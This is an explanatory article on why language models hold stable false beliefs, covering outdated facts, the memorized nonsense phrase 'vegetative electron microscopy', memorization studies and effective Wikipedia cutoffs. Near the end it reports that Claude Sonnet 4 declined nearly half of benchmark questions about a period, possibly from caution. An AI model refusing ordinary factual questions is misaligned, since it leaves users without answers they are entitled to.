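# Outdated and memorized factual errors as stable false beliefs in language models

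## Background: what a stable false belief is

A language model learns from a very large collection of text to predict which words come next, and it answers questions by making such predictions. Many of its wrong answers change when a user asks again, but a stable false belief is a wrong factual answer that the model gives reliably.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give an example of an error that is not stable. When asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these arbitrary errors from cases in which a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data. Their detector measures how much the meaning of an answer varies between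 attempts, so it can flag the sotorasib answer but not a false answer that stays the same.

Stable false beliefs are errors in a model's stored knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights without search or supplied documents. A model with a search tool may well answer correctly while its stored knowledge remains wrong.

### Three kinds of error

A superseded fact is a statement that was once true but no longer is. Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister of the United Kingdom in July 2024. If a user asked in 2025 who the prime minister was and a model answered Sunak, the model would be stating a superseded fact.

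Other errors were never true and spread by copying. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in scientific papers and sounds like a laboratory technique, but no such technique exists. A model trained on enough copies of the phrase may produce it when completing a sentence about microscopes. Duplication means that the same or nearly the same text appears many times in the training data.

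Entity confusion means attributing facts about one person, place or thing to another. The basketball player Michael Jordan shares his name with a prominent computer scientist, and a model that credited the scientist with the player's six championships would be confusing the two. Every document behind this error may be accurate, so removing false statements from the training data would not fix it.

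Superseded facts can be divided further by whether the change came before or after the model's training cutoff, the date at which, according to its developer, the collection of its training data ended. A model with a December 2023 cutoff could not have learned that Starmer took office, and its answer "Sunak" agrees with everything in its training data. Its mistake is at most a failure to allow for the time that has passed. A model with a December 2024 cutoff had both names in its data, with about twenty months of news about Prime Minister Sunak and five about Prime Minister Starmer. If it still answers "Sunak", the old fact has prevailed over the new one, and the explanation has to lie in the data or the training. Counting both models' answers as the same failure would confuse missing information with information that was present but outweighed.

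### Four tests of stability

A wrong answer can be stable in some respects but not others, so it helps to test separately whether the model repeats it when sampled many times, given a reworded question, asked related questions, or challenged.

The most exact definition is based on repeated sampling. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) first take the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the likeliest next word. They then draw 15 more answers to the same question with some randomness. A separate program compares the answers in pairs and treats two as equivalent if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 samples are equivalent to it, the result is a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues found that such errors do not become rarer in larger models and that existing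 detectors often miss them.

All 16 of those answers respond to one wording of the question, so they don't show whether the model has learned a claim or only a sequence of words. The rewording test checks this by asking the same question in different words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make this part of a requirement they call coherence, which says that a change of phrasing that preserves the meaning should not change the belief a researcher finds. In their example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" means the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A copied phrase could easily fail this test, because the model might complete one familiar sentence with it every time and never produce it in any other setting.

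Related questions test whether the error affects a model's other answers. A model that treats Sunak as the current prime minister should also say that the Conservatives are in government and place him at 10 Downing Street. If it names Sunak but then describes a Labour government, the error is isolated. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) measured this kind of consistency with Leap-of-Thought, a set of questions that require simple inferences, and measured accuracy alongside it. Larger models tended to be somewhat more consistent in both the Claude and Mistral families, but Claude 1.2, an older model, scored highest on both measures. Greater consistency has a drawback when a belief is false, because the error then affects more answers.

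The last test is whether the model keeps its answer when a user objects or offers contrary evidence. The result is hard to interpret. After learning from raw text, most chat models are trained further on human ratings, which, as Herrmann and Levinstein put it, makes them better at telling users what they want to hear. Such a model may abandon a true answer as readily as a false one when someone says "Are you sure?". A fair test therefore also challenges correct answers, to see whether the false one holds up about as well.

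### Why "belief", and what remains doubtful

In the phrase "stable false belief", "belief" describes behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* quotes a definition of this kind from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text consistent with it, when asked directly. This definition doesn't require consciousness or a feeling of conviction.

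A description of this kind is useful if it predicts what the model will do next. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others asking for a decision or offering a bet. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often shifted when the same choice was framed as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

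Smolin and Wilder's results are decent support for using the vocabulary of belief, at least with strong models, but they don't automatically extend to stored facts. The models were judging uncertain cases from evidence in the prompt, which is a different task from recalling who holds an office. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

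One reason for denying that language models have beliefs is that beliefs are judged by a particular standard. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a mind can represent many things without believing them, and that a belief is defective if it is untrue. Training rewards a model for predicting text, even when the text is false, so some critics conclude that a model only predicts sequences and has no view about the world. Herrmann and Levinstein think these critics are wrong to infer how a system does its job from what it was trained for. They note that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth in some domains because doing so helped. They consider it an open empirical question whether a given model does anything similar, and are willing to drop the word "belief" if it does not.

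They also doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's stable beliefs, and would rather look inside the model. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Probes have weaknesses too. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that seemed to detect truth and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth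 in the original sentences. Research on falsehoods that experimenters deliberately teach a model combines behavioural and internal evidence in a measure called belief depth.

It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model, meaning one fixed set of weights, or to a single conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Typically, around half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So an error that a model repeats throughout one long conversation may belong to that conversation, and a tester has to find it again in new conversations before attributing it to the model.

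### How training favours one answer over another

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token. Training is meant to reduce the average of these penalties, called the cross-entropy loss.

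Suppose the same opening words occur 1,000 times in the data, followed 700 times by answer A and 300 times by answer B. If the model gives A the probability p and B the remainder, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at p = 0.7 it falls to 0.61. It then rises to 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99, because the 300 occurrences of B are penalised heavily. The minimum is at exactly p = 0.7, where 0.7/p equals 0.3/(1 − p), so the model does best by reproducing the shares in the data. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, state the general result that, for every context that occurs in the text, only the true distribution of next words minimises the loss.

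This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. If A is the outdated answer and B the current one, the optimum is still 70 percent A. But the shares that matter are those after a particular context, and they can differ between contexts. "The prime minister in 2023 was" and "The prime minister in 2025 is" have different continuations in the data, and a model that has learned to use the date can distinguish them.

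A separate step called decoding turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that the model computes a raw score z for each token, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). In their example with four candidate tokens, the leading one has a probability of 0.64 at temperature 1, 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and 0.45 at temperature 2. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software usually uses greedy decoding at that setting.

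Dividing the scores by the temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one, as *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (2023) also derives. Tan and colleagues drew their 15 samples at temperature 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling and makes an uneven split look much more uneven.

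If a model exactly matches the shares of two competing answers split 70/30, squaring those probabilities gives 0.49 and 0.09. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the majority answer a probability of 0.49/0.58, or about 84 percent. The chance that 15 independent samples all give that answer is 0.845 to the fifteenth power, or about 8 percent. The same calculation for more uneven splits gives the following results.

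| Split in the data | Majority answer's probability at temperature 0.5 | All 15 samples agree on it, temperature 1 | All 15 samples agree on it, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 84.5% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 90/10 | 98.8% | 21% | 83% |
| 95/5 | 99.7% | 46% | 96% |

At temperature zero, a model that is split 51 to 49 between two answers gives the majority answer every time, just as it would if the split were 95 to 5.

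A model can therefore seem completely certain of a false majority answer even though one relevant text in ten gave the correct one. In the 90/10 case, it would meet Tan and colleagues' definition of a self-consistent error about five times in six. The correct answer would still have a probability of 10 percent, but 15 samples at temperature 0.5 would usually not include it, so unanimous samples are weaker evidence about the training data than they seem.

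All this is an idealisation. Saunshi and colleagues say that no real model can be expected to reach the optimum, because its data, size and training procedure are limited. Later training on human ratings changes the probabilities again. There is also some theoretical reason to expect models to exaggerate differences in frequency. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analysed recommendation systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and showed that small differences in frequency can lead to disproportionate differences in what the system recommends. Experiments that control the mix of right and wrong answers in the training data are needed to test whether language models match their frequencies.

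The example also treats each answer as a single choice, but a decoder picks one token at a time. The right answer might appear in 60 percent of the texts, split evenly among three wordings with different first words, while the other 40 percent all give the wrong answer in the same wording. Greedy decoding would then start the wrong answer, because its first word has a 40 percent share and each of the others has only 20. Text that people copy word for word has this advantage over text they write in their own words.

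A model that gives "the same answer every time" may still word it differently, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order in which the server adds up numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. The effect on the facts was slight. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, including Feynman's date of birth, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Such differences are another reason for Tan and colleagues' rule of comparing meanings instead of exact words.

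Evidence from a real training run supports the broad idea that models recall facts better when those facts appear more often in their training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, a model with public training text and public checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training). They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mention both its subject and its object, such as France and Paris. After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was weak at 10,000 steps but strong by 30,000. Recall in English reached about 80 percent by step 50,000 and hardly improved afterwards.

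Frequency did not explain everything, because the model also recalled a fair number of facts that were rare in a given language. Liu and colleagues argue that it had learned most of these in English and carried them over. Their result is a correlation, since they did not alter the training text to see what would change, and a document that mentions France and Paris may not say that one is the capital of the other. They also tested recall of true facts, not falsehoods. The loss function gives no reason why a frequent falsehood should be harder to learn than a frequent truth, but showing that a model has learned a falsehood requires one that researchers can trace through the training data.

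## "Vegetative electron microscopy": a copied scanning error

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase. Electron microscopes form images with a beam of electrons instead of light, and the two common techniques are scanning and transmission electron microscopy. "Vegetative" describes plant growth, or bacterial cells that are growing rather than dormant as spores. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports that Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase by April 2025, and that several language models wrote it when given the right opening text.

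### Where the phrase came from

Snoswell and colleagues trace the phrase to two unrelated mistakes. One happened when two 1950s articles from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* were digitised. The software read straight across the two-column pages, joining "vegetative" on the left to "electron microscopy" on the right. Two months earlier, Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about retracted research, had published much the same explanation for a single article from 1959. That explanation was a conjecture by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who hunts for fraudulent papers. It is well supported. The printed page has "vegetative cell wall" in one column and "by means of electron microscopy" in the other, and a Google search for the nonsense phrase returned the 1959 article, as one would expect if its digital text contained the phrase.

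The other mistake is a translation error. The Farsi words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot. Readers pointed this out in comments under the original story, and Retraction Watch ran a follow-up about it later that month. Snoswell and colleagues use the similarity to explain why the phrase appears in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019.

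For the published papers, the Farsi explanation seems more plausible than the one Magazinov first proposed. He suspected that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the scanned article and that other authors had then plagiarised the model's text. But the 2017 paper is three years older than the earliest model in which Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase. A later correction also supports the Farsi explanation. In one of the affected papers, the publisher MDPI changed "vegetative" to "scanning", the word a Farsi-speaking author would have meant. How the phrase got into papers from the 2020s is much less certain. Their authors could have made the same translation error, copied an earlier paper or used a chatbot, and nobody has established which.

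The phrase went unnoticed until November 2022, when a Russian chemist flagged it on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. The paper containing it was about removing ibuprofen from wastewater, and another investigator matched that paper to a Telegram advertisement selling authorship. Springer Nature retracted it in 2024. When the phrase appeared in a different paper, Elsevier at first defended it, saying its editor read it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". That reading doesn't fit, because the material was cellulose made by bacteria. According to Snoswell and colleagues, Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

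### Which models completed it

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. The snippets came from the two 1950s articles, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, which draws on an interview with Witzenberger. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently continued with the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The team also reported that a version of GPT-3.5 gave the nonsense phrase 2.2 times the probability of the next most likely continuation.

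The researchers concluded that the phrase entered the training data between GPT-2 and GPT-3. They compared what was known about each model's data and named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as the most likely source. Freethink notes that they could do so only because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

No one seems to have published a test of the phrase on any model from 2026. A new test would be harder to interpret, because recent training data probably include the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense.

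### How copies lead to recall

The Queensland test resembles a standard measure of verbatim memorization. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) count a passage as extractable if a model reproduces it exactly under greedy decoding when given the text that came before it in the training data. They tested whether GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), could produce the last 50 tokens of passages that occurred between 2 and about 900 times in its training data.

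Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages recalled by roughly the same number of percentage points. Passages with only a few copies were rarely recalled. With a prompt of 150 tokens, the 2.7-billion-parameter model recalled 53.6 percent of passages that had 100 copies. Longer prompts also increased recall. The largest model recalled 33 percent of the test passages from 50 tokens of context and 65 percent from 450. A model can therefore have memorized a passage that hardly any user will ever see, because few people type the words that precede it.

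Size had a similar effect, with a model ten times larger reproducing 19 percentage points more of the passages. This makes the dating of "vegetative electron microscopy" less certain. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it could have memorized a passage that was in both models' training data but that GPT-2 didn't memorize. BERT is also a poor comparison, because it was trained to fill in deleted words instead of continuing text. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model trained that way reproduced only 3.5 percent of passages that appeared 100 times in its training data. Common Crawl remains a plausible source, but the models that completed the phrase differ from those that didn't in size or training method as well as data.

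The number of copies matters even more when the model writes without a prompt from the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence with 10 copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, so the rate grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies. A model that perfectly minimized its loss would generate it only 10 times as often, so real models exaggerate differences in frequency here. This may be partly because the model must get every token right to reproduce a long passage. If more copies raise the average probability of each token from 0.70 to 0.92, the probability of 25 correct tokens in a row rises more than 900-fold.

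Both studies used duplicates that were already on the web, and text that people copy often may also be easy to predict. In one dataset that Carlini and colleagues examined, sequences with about 140 copies were recalled more often than those with 160 to 200, apparently because many of the sequences with about 140 copies were mostly blank space.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by inserting the copies themselves. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, to which they added book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly chose whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The table shows the AUROC for telling inserted texts from those left out, using only the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

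| Copies inserted | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effect on this measure grows from almost nothing with one copy to unmistakable with 64. Exact recall can take more copies to change. With the smaller training set, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's loss, but verbatim recall began to differ only at 16.

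A model can still reproduce text that appears only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined Comma, an open model, writing without any prompt. Among 1,767 outputs that contained at least 50 copied tokens in a row, the opening of the copied stretch occurred only once in the training data in 18 percent of cases, and 100 times or more in 40 percent. Since most text on the web occurs once, the risk for any particular unduplicated passage is still very low.

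### Dilution and timing

Memorization depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the training data. When Wei and colleagues put the same insertions into 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized them less well on nearly every task. If only the proportion mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 80 in 500 billion, or 2,400 in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. But the larger Hubble models also memorized from fewer copies than the smaller ones, and developers have usually increased model size and data together.

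"Vegetative electron microscopy" persists in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, even though dilution in larger training sets should, by itself, have made it fade. Larger models may have made up for the dilution, or the number of copies may have grown too, since each new paper added the phrase to the web and a single scanned article can appear on many sites. The developers have not disclosed enough about their data for outsiders to decide between these explanations.

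Memorization also depends on when the copies occur during training. Wei and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of its training, while texts confined to the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the verbatim memorization in Pythia, another open model family, happens early. The two findings are compatible if a model memorizes passages early but retains only those that keep appearing in its training data.

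### Why a rare phrase needs few copies

A few dozen copies of an error would do little to change a model's answer about a well-known fact, because thousands of other texts would contradict them. But the nonsense phrase always follows the peculiar opening words of the garbled passage from the 1950s. Because the data contain no other continuation, the average loss for giving the phrase a probability p is −ln p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1. The number of copies then affects how close p gets to 1.

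Text written before 2022 also contained no correction for a model to learn, since the first public objections date from that year. People had no reason to write that vegetative electron microscopy doesn't exist until someone claimed that it did.

In ordinary scientific prose, a model may never produce "vegetative electron microscopy" because correct terms compete with it. For example, vast numbers of papers in the training data follow "we examined the samples by" with "scanning electron microscopy" or "transmission electron microscopy".

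### A memorized string or a false belief?

The evidence is mixed on whether models produce the phrase consistently under repeated sampling. Snoswell and colleagues say that GPT-3 did, but the published ratio for GPT-3.5 favors the phrase by only 2.2 to 1. If only two continuations were possible, the phrase would have a probability of 69 percent at temperature 1 and 83 percent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0.5, all 15 samples in the test by Tan and colleagues would contain the phrase only about 6 percent of the time. Greedy decoding would still produce it every time.

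Rewording is a harder test, and nobody has published a result for this phrase. The Hubble experiments give some reason to expect models to fail it. The 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail almost perfectly when given most of a biography that had appeared 16 times in training, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. When each biography appeared many times in training, a model trained on varied paraphrases did better from the name alone than one trained on identical copies. So repeating the exact words seems to be a poor way to teach a model something it can use in other contexts.

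Snoswell and colleagues did not ask any model what vegetative electron microscopy is, how it differs from scanning electron microscopy or whether it exists. It is therefore also unknown whether models would treat the technique as real when answering related questions, or continue to do so when challenged. The experiment does not fully support Freethink's headline. The only recorded explanation of the phrase as a real technique came from a person, the Elsevier editor.

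There is slight evidence that at least one of these models could recognise nonsense of this kind. In *Use of large language models to identify pseudo‐information*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified the invented technical terms in a parody of a scientific paper. The parody did not contain "vegetative electron microscopy", and its joke title and author name made the task easier. Even if a model would reject a phrase when asked to assess it, it may still use that phrase to complete a passage.

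A proper test would need a control, because chat models tend to go along with a question's assumptions and might invent a plausible account of any technique a user names. An experimenter could also ask about "vegetative mass spectrometry", a phrase that presumably appears rarely or never in the training data. If the model explained both techniques equally readily, its answer about the microscope would be weak evidence of a stored false belief. For now, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is best described as a memorized string.

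### Why it is hard to remove

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, is the usual remedy for memorization. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues showed that removing exact repeated strings cuts verbatim memorization about tenfold. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the one trained on deduplicated data emitted about 20 times less training text when generating text without a prompt. The benefit was smaller with prompts from the training data. Carlini and colleagues found that recall fell from 3.6 to 1.2 percent for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. They found no improvement for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because near-duplicates had escaped the filter.

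Deduplication would do little about this error. The exact-match method used in these experiments deletes repeated strings of at least 50 tokens, which could reduce many copies of the same scanned article to one. The 22 papers are different documents that share a three-word phrase, so they would all remain in the training data.

A developer could filter out every page containing the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. Outsiders can't do even this, because Common Crawl is millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers have the resources to search, and companies such as OpenAI don't disclose exactly what they train on. Correcting the published papers helps only future models, and only if the old versions are no longer in the archives.

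Removing the phrase from a finished model requires access to its weights, and existing methods are imprecise. Wei and colleagues tried three techniques for removing selected texts from the largest Hubble model, which had been trained on each text 256 times. All three also damaged its recall of similar texts that it was supposed to keep.

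## Old copies of Wikipedia in web crawls

People keep editing Wikipedia articles, but copies of earlier versions remain on other websites and in web archives. A language model trained on web text therefore learns from many versions of the same article, and the outdated ones may outnumber the latest. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured which version a model has learned best. They call that version's date the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, as distinct from the training cutoff its developer reports. A model can have a different effective cutoff for news.

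### Measuring the effective cutoff

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It equals e raised to the model's cross-entropy loss (the average penalty per token) on that text. A perplexity of 8 means the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among eight tokens every time.

Cheng and colleagues downloaded 85 monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of each of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of results in each month and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff. Perplexities of unrelated models are not comparable, so they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1.

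The method requires a model's probabilities but not its training data. To check the results, the team searched the training data of models whose developers had published it, nearly 4 trillion tokens in all. For each article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and kept those that differed from at least one monthly version of the article by less than 20 percent of their characters. They assigned each copy to the month whose version it most resembled.

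They ran a similar test on New York Times articles, using 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity began to rise early that year, consistent with the reported cutoffs. A new news article adds to the older ones instead of replacing them, so web crawls don't contain earlier versions of it.

### Which versions the models matched

The Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J model families were trained on the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. The Pile includes a dump (a complete copy) of Wikipedia from March 2020, repeated three times. All three families predicted the March 2020 versions best, with a sharp dip in perplexity at that month.

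RedPajama is an open imitation of the training data behind Meta's LLaMA. It contains a Wikipedia dump from March 2023, but the models trained on it best predicted versions of Wikipedia articles from mid-2019.

FalconRW was trained only on RefinedWeb, a filtered web collection that excludes everything on wikipedia.org. It still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020, because other websites had republished the articles and a filter on web addresses doesn't catch those copies.

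Model size made little difference. Within each family, the minimum fell at the same date for all sizes tested, from 460 million to 12 billion parameters for Pythia and from 7 to 65 billion for LLaMA. Every model was tested on the same articles, so the differences between families can't be due to some months' articles being harder to predict.

### Why old versions win

A new crawl also collects pages that nobody has updated for years. Cheng and colleagues found that crawls from 2023 contain many Wikipedia versions dating back as far as 2016. In RedPajama, over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents they found predate 2023, even though the collection includes the 2023 dump. Some of these copies were current when crawled but outdated by the time of training, because RedPajama includes C4, a cleaned crawl from April 2019, and five other crawls from 2019 to 2023.

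Deduplication should have removed most of the copies, but it missed many that differ only trivially. RefinedWeb contains two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty in which a long passage is identical except for its reference numbers (note 147 in one is note 148 in the other). C4's filter was supposed to delete any repeated passage of three sentences, but it missed two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differ only in their line breaks. RedPajama's web data even contain ten exact copies of a text about Adam Sandler.

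Old copies of a page can give its current version a higher perplexity than an outdated one. Suppose a collection contains nine copies of a football club's article from 2019 and one from 2023. The nine differ only in their reference numbers, so a filter for exact duplicates keeps them all. Since 2019, editors have changed 20 of the first 512 tokens, such as the manager's name. At each of those places, a model that matches the proportions in its data gives the old wording a probability of 90 percent and the new wording 10 percent. The loss on the new wording is therefore higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, at each place and by 44 in total. This averages 0.086 per token over the 512 tokens, which makes the perplexity of the 2023 version 9 percent higher than that of the 2019 version.

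| Copies from 2019 | Copies from 2023 | Probability of the 2019 wording | Perplexity of the 2023 version, relative to the 2019 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 9% higher |
| 9 | 3 | 75% | 4% higher |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | equal |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 4% lower |

Removing the near-duplicates would leave one old copy and one current copy. Including the current version three times, as the Pile does with its Wikipedia dump, would still leave it outnumbered if all nine old copies remained.

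If the copies come from many dates, then by the same reasoning the best-predicted version is near the median copy. The version after an edit has lower perplexity than the version before it only if more than half of the copies are newer than the edit. One recent dump therefore can't move the effective cutoff to its own date while most copies are older. This calculation ignores that real models can use earlier sentences as clues to which version they are continuing.

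Pythia's developers trained one set of models on the full Pile and another on a deduplicated copy, which comes close to an experiment on the effect of deduplication. Deduplication removed the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 Wikipedia dump but left older versions from web crawls. Cheng and colleagues found that the models trained on the deduplicated copy had no sharp minimum and an earlier effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

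### Limits of the measure

The effective cutoff describes whole documents. The opening of an article contains reference numbers and sentences that nobody has edited in years, along with a few facts that have changed. A model could match the 2019 version of a country's article and still correctly name the president who took office in 2022, because that information was in news reports it was trained on. Perplexity on a page is therefore only indirect evidence of which year's answers the model gives.

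Many models also have broad minima. FalconRW's perplexity was low from late 2019 to early 2021, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating an effective cutoff as a spread of dates. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 makes shallow dips look as deep as steep ones. In the example above, even a majority of nine to one changes the perplexity by only 9 percent.

The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, and its firm conclusions concern those with public training data. Llama 2 and Mistral matched much earlier versions of Wikipedia than their release dates would suggest, and Google's Gemma matched versions from roughly 2021. But the researchers could not verify the results for closed models as they could for OLMo, Ai2's open model, according to Marc Marone, one of the researchers, in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025).

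### Tests on newer models

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the Wikipedia test on five newer models, all with a reported training cutoff of December 2023. The Wikipedia versions that best matched the models were between three and just over five years older than that cutoff.

They compared this with a test of verb tense. Given an opening such as "In 2022 there", a model may continue with "was" or "were", or with "is", "are" or "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future forms are more likely than past forms. The table gives both results for the five newer models and two older ones.

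| Model | Reported training cutoff | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 7B | February/March 2023 | February/March 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
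| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Across 13 models, the verb-tense year missed the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average and the Wikipedia date missed it by 2.71, so verb tense is the better way to estimate when a model's training data ended. The Wikipedia dates may still be correct, because they measure which version of Wikipedia a model predicts best. OLMo 2 7B can treat 2023 as past and still best predict Wikipedia as it was in 2018, because it learns tense from all kinds of writing about years and an article's wording from copies of that article. However, the Wikipedia dates for two sizes of Llama 3.2 differ by 18 months, which suggests that these dates are imprecise.

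Perplexity tests need access to a model's probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find sudden drops in answer quality. For Llama 3.1, the drop came around October 2023, more than four years after the Wikipedia versions that its 8-billion-parameter model matches best. The two results are compatible because a 2023 event has no outdated 2019 version for the model to learn instead.

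Some models' performance dropped at two points. Claude Sonnet 4's answers became worse for questions about events from February 2023 onward and almost entirely failed for those after December 2024, close to the January 2025 cutoff stated by its developer, Anthropic. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's main training data ended in early 2023 and that later training added a more selective set of texts. However, the model declined to answer nearly half of the questions about the period between the two drops, so some of the decline may reflect caution instead of missing knowledge.

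### The dates developers report

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguished a model's reliable knowledge cutoff, the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", from its training data cutoff, the end of the broader range of data used. The two dates were August 2025 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and February and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, both were January 2026. By November 2026, the page gave June 2026 for all four current models and referred readers to another page for the two separate dates.

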